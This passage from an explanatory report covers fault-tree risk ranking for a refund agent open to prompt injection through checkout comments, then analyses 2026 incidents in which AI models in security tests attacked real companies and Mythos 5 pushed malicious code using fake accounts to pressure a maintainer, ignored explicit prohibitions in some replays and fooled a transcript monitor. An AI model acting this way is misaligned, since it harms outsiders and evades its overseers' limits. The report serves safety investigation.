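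The retry loop is much harder to measure. To be 95% confident that it pays twice in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 conversations with no double payments. The shop would do better to test the causes separately, by delaying the payment service's confirmation in a test copy and checking how often real confirmations take more than ten seconds.

Attackers cause a different problem because they choose when to act. The 2% chance that injected text arrives only reflects past behavior. A fraudster who discovers that checkout comments can produce refunds will add such a comment to every order. Each attempt has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% chance of working, so 50 attempts, if independent, have a 64% chance of producing at least one refund. The fraudster can also reuse whatever wording comes closest to working. For any route that an attacker can start, the shop should rank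 the remaining events as if the attack were certain to arrive.

A model's behavior also varies with its context, which can undermine the arithmetic even without an attacker. Suppose half of the conversations containing injected text are short and half are long, and both the model and the check do worse in long ones:

| Conversations | Model obeys | Check approves | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
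| Long | 18% | 35% | 6.3% |
| Average | 10% | 20% | 3.2% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 2%, but the true rate is 3.2% because the mistakes tend to happen in the same conversations. Conversation length is a shared cause, even if the check runs on ordinary code. The shop can correct for this only if it knows which features of the context matter. Bensalem and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of keeping such guarantees valid as conditions change after deployment.

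### Which changes require a new ranking

Some changes affect only a number in the tree, while others add new routes to harm.

| Change | What may be different | What the shop should redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or an update by the supplier | How often the model obeys injected text, and how far its mistakes overlap with those of a model-based check | Measure every event that involves the model |
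| Edited instructions | What the model requests, and sometimes who has permission to do what | Measure the model's behavior, and look for new routes if permissions changed |
| Added tool | What the agent can do, alone and combined with every existing tool | Repeat the hazard analysis, redraw the tree and measure the new events |
| New source of text, such as shared notes | How injected text can arrive | Add the new route and measure it |
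| Edited retry loop or permission check | How often that code fails | Test the code, including slow confirmations and late records |
| New kind of fraud, with no change to the agent | How often attacks arrive, and which wording they use | Update those probabilities |

Adding a tool usually requires the most work. In an agent with ten tools, adding an eleventh creates ten new pairs and 45 new groups of three. The hazard analysis can rule out most of these, but somebody has to consider them.

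After any change, the shop also has to recalculate the ranking of unchanged parts, because two of the measures depend on the total risk. If it removes checkout comments and closes the injection route completely, the total risk falls to 0.0001. The retry loop's share then rises from 20% to 100%, and its risk achievement worth rises from 2,000 to 10,000. Recalculating takes only a few seconds, unlike measuring the model's behavior again.

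Agents that update themselves make retesting much harder. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* gives a formula for counting the combinations of component versions. With ten saved versions of each of three components, there are 1,300 combinations of two or more components, and one new version adds 120 more.

The researchers compared ways of catching harmful combinations of updates on the 157 AgentDojo cases. Retesting the whole agent after each update took 1,200 extra runs per update and still missed 6 of the 22 failures. A test run could reveal a bad combination only if it happened to use both updates. Checking every action while the agent worked missed one failure but added 104 seconds to each task. The researchers' own monitor keeps a map of which updates might interact and checks an action only when it brings such a group together. It missed two failures, checked about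 a third of the actions and added 33 seconds per task. It relies on a language model to identify plausible interactions, so it can miss any that the model leaves out.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) reduces the work of retesting written-down rules by translating them into a database language. A program can then update only the conclusions that a change affects, instead of recomputing them all. The shop can't use this method to find out whether a new model obeys checkout comments more often than the old one.

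Nuclear plants that use section 50.69 must review their classifications at least once every two refueling outages, which usually means every three or four years. A model supplier may release several new versions in that time. The shop should record the exact model, instructions and tools behind each probability in its tree, so that it can see which numbers are out of date after an update.

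## How investigators divided the causes of the 2026 test incidents

The shop can draw its fault tree before anything goes wrong, but in the summer of 2026 two organizations had to trace the causes of incidents that had already happened. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that its models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people. Both organizations had to determine which causes lay in the test and which lay in the model.

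### Four incidents and two explanations

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner built all four exercises. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

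| Model | Other trouble in the exercise | What the model did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The intended solution is uncertain | Published a malicious package in a public software repository and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down partway through | Broke into an outside system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognized a real company |
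| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded and changed the company's user records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered an outside system and read personal information | Part of the exercise |

The first disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the four incidents. Anthropic initially thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation and so seemed to believe it was one. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

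### The connection, the prompt and the task

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It did not test this, but there was little need to, because a model with no route to outside systems can't enter them.

The prompt's role is harder to assess. It contained a false statement, and a model that relies on its instructions will give less weight to evidence against them, but Anthropic reports no replay with that statement removed. It did replay the recorded runs with other text added, which shows what the models would have done with better information.

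Opus 4.7 lacked information about whether it was permitted to access its target's systems. It already described the target as a real company, so more evidence of that made little difference. It acted against the company's systems in 69% of unmodified replays and in 67% of replays that included a record showing the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading data rather than changing it. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

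Mythos 5 was also more likely to stop when reminded that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It never stopped in replays without the reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. A vague prompt was therefore part of the cause here too, although a clearer prompt at the start might not have helped much in a run that lasted many hours.

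The task itself mattered most clearly for the internal research model, which lost its target and had no way to quit. Anthropic replayed the run with a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model quit within four turns of discovering the loss every time. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, so a working command would probably have prevented that incident too, but Anthropic has not replayed that run.

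### How the models handled signs that the internet was real

Anthropic showed the tool results from Mythos 5's run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly judged only 1% that way.

Some of that gap may be reasonable, because the copies had not read the prompt's false statement about the internet, and a model that had read it was right to be more doubtful. Showing the copies the prompt along with each result would separate the effect of trusting the prompt from the effect of bias.

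Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, though the prompt had not changed and there was more evidence that the internet was real. The share rose back to about 40% after the scaffold compacted the conversation for the second time. This suggests that the accumulated context helped sustain the model's account, and that the cause was not only in the weights.

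Anthropic then strengthened the signs of a real internet at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. This raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%.

A single run can give a misleading picture of a model's judgment. In the original run, the internal research model stopped attacking when it recognized a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed down within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, and it never did when the company name was fictitious. Recognizing the company therefore made a difference, but the model usually continued the attack. These results support a warning from July, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, that three isolated incidents were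 not a controlled comparison.

The most direct test of how much the model contributed to an incident is to replay the recorded context with a different model. At the moment of commitment, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, the newer Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. In replays of the internal model's run, however, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. These replays covered a single turn, and the newer models were continuing another model's work.

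Anthropic also traced Mythos 5's behavior to its training, though it found no single root cause. The company had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and it now calls this a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Both versions came from the same partly trained model, which makes the comparison unusually good evidence about training. However, the scores come from 12 simulated scenarios, and the final training of Mythos 5 also penalized unnecessary questions, so the missing exercises may not be the only difference between the versions.

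### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

UK AISI gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, which was tested across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

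AISI's August report left open how far the model had recognized that it was acting against real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, approached this by changing what the model knew:

1. They restarted the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, using a compacted summary of its earlier work.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.
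3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the tool results so that nothing reached the outside world.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more than half the time that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

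Järviniemi and colleagues stress the three runs that ignored the prohibition, which are certainly alarming. For attribution, the other 22 matter just as much. Information about the maintainer left the attack rate unchanged, while an explicit order cut it from every sample to about one in eight. (With 25 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

In its October assessment, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In September, Anthropic had found no attempt by its models to hide evidence of their actions. The fake accounts were worse in this respect because they were a means of deceiving a person. But calling the conduct dishonest doesn't explain why the model did it.

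### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Attempted delivery (%) | Main reason given for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
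| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult. It might attack if the obstacles were smaller.

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, meaning whether they act as intended and respect limits. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects such a test may behave differently when it doesn't. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

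XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The training experiment gives some support to Anthropic's explanation, but it doesn't rule out the other, because it also used simulated scenarios.

Anthropic ran a similar simulation in September and found far higher rates for the newer models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and its testing program tried to provoke bad behavior. In both simulations, Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than the newer Claude models but, as with the scaffold experiments, the percentages are not estimates of the rate in ordinary use.

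### Which claims rest on interventions

| Claim | Main evidence | What stayed untested |
|---|---|---|
| The open connection was necessary | The design of the tests | Nothing important |
| The false statement about internet access misled the models | Transcripts | Replays without the statement |
| A task with no way forward pushed models beyond their limits | Replays of one model with a way to quit | The same scenarios with a solvable task |
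| Signs of a real target alone did not stop Mythos 5 | Replays by both teams | Whole runs with those signs from the start |
| Mythos 5 reasoned toward the convenient answer | Transcripts, questions and comparisons between models | Cases where "simulated" is the inconvenient answer |
| Newer Claude models are better aligned | Replays and simulations with the model swapped | Their behavior when they don't suspect a test |

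Both teams put the most emphasis on the claim about convenient reasoning, which has the least direct support. AISI found that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability can't explain them. Every invalid argument favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. But a model that simply assumed it was in a simulation would make the same one-sided mistakes. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. An investigator could separate the two explanations with a task that the model can complete only if its surroundings are real. A model that reasons toward finishing the task should then argue that its surroundings are real.

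The two sets of replays also seem to give different results for Mythos 5. In Anthropic's, the model dropped its original plan every time it was given one line stating that a host was live on the public internet, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated route instead. In AISI's, none of 16 additions to the same effect stopped the model. The placement of the text may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result and followed the model for a few turns, while AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work and allowed 50 turns. Scope reminders lost more than half their effect within three turns, so a fact in a summary could easily lose its effect too. The targets also differed, however, and only a trial of both versions on the same transcript would show whether placement was the cause.

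Anthropic writes that in practice it trusts the models' reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a strange preference for questions of cause, since the models' own account misled Anthropic in July. Anthropic does trust comparisons between conditions, such as the replays, more than any single rate. When it examined the models' internals, it found hints of unspoken doubt in 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, but it considers this inconclusive.

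### Cause, blame and the best place to repair

A fault tree would join the two causes of these incidents with an AND-gate, because outside systems are harmed only if the connection is open *and* the model attacks. Closing the connection would have prevented every incident, and so would a model that stayed within its task. Evidence for one cause is therefore not evidence against the other. A Shapley value would assign half of the harm to each cause, but no experiment could confirm that split.

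Blame depends on what people knew and what they had a duty to do. The open connection played the same causal part in both cases, but TechSpot reports that Anthropic's resulted from a misunderstanding with its partner, whereas AISI opened its connection on purpose. AISI has acknowledged that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". According to Cyber Daily, a configuration error also left AISI's tasks with no apparent solution, and AISI had assumed that models with alignment training did not need explicit limits. Replaying Mythos 5 can't show whether that assumption was reasonable in July 2026, because that is a question about AISI's judgment. The same is true of Anthropic's decision, made on weak evidence, to leave out the training exercises.

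Which part is best to fix depends on where the system will run next. For a security test, isolating the environment is quick and works whatever the model does. Isolation doesn't help with a coding agent that needs the internet for its ordinary work, so the model itself has to respect limits or something else has to stop it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls for environments that prevent harm however the model behaves, and treats the model's failures as a separate problem that also needs work.

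A useful repair can be to a component that had no part in the incident. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation and treated the activity as allowed. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. If the refund shop uses a second model as a judge, it should test the judge with and without the planner's explanation, because a judge that reads the explanation can repeat the planner's mistake.

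### Investigators who had helped set up the tests

Anthropic trained the models, switched off their safeguards and ran the exercises that its partner built. As the developer, it had a reason to blame the environment, and its first explanation does. Its second explanation goes against its own interest, which makes it more credible. AISI, which designed the test that went wrong and then investigated the model in it, had a reason to blame the model. It published its account of the test in August and limited the October investigation to the model, so its replays don't compare the test's role with the model's.

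Agreement between the two investigations is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked separately with separate tools. The teams discussed their findings with each other, and both built their simulations on versions of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released. AISI also used Opus 5 to run its simulated scenarios.

Both organizations have brought in METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic agreed to give it transcripts and access to employees for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is sharing its transcripts. METR could find mistakes in either account by reading them. It would have to run the models again to test the false prompt or a solvable task.
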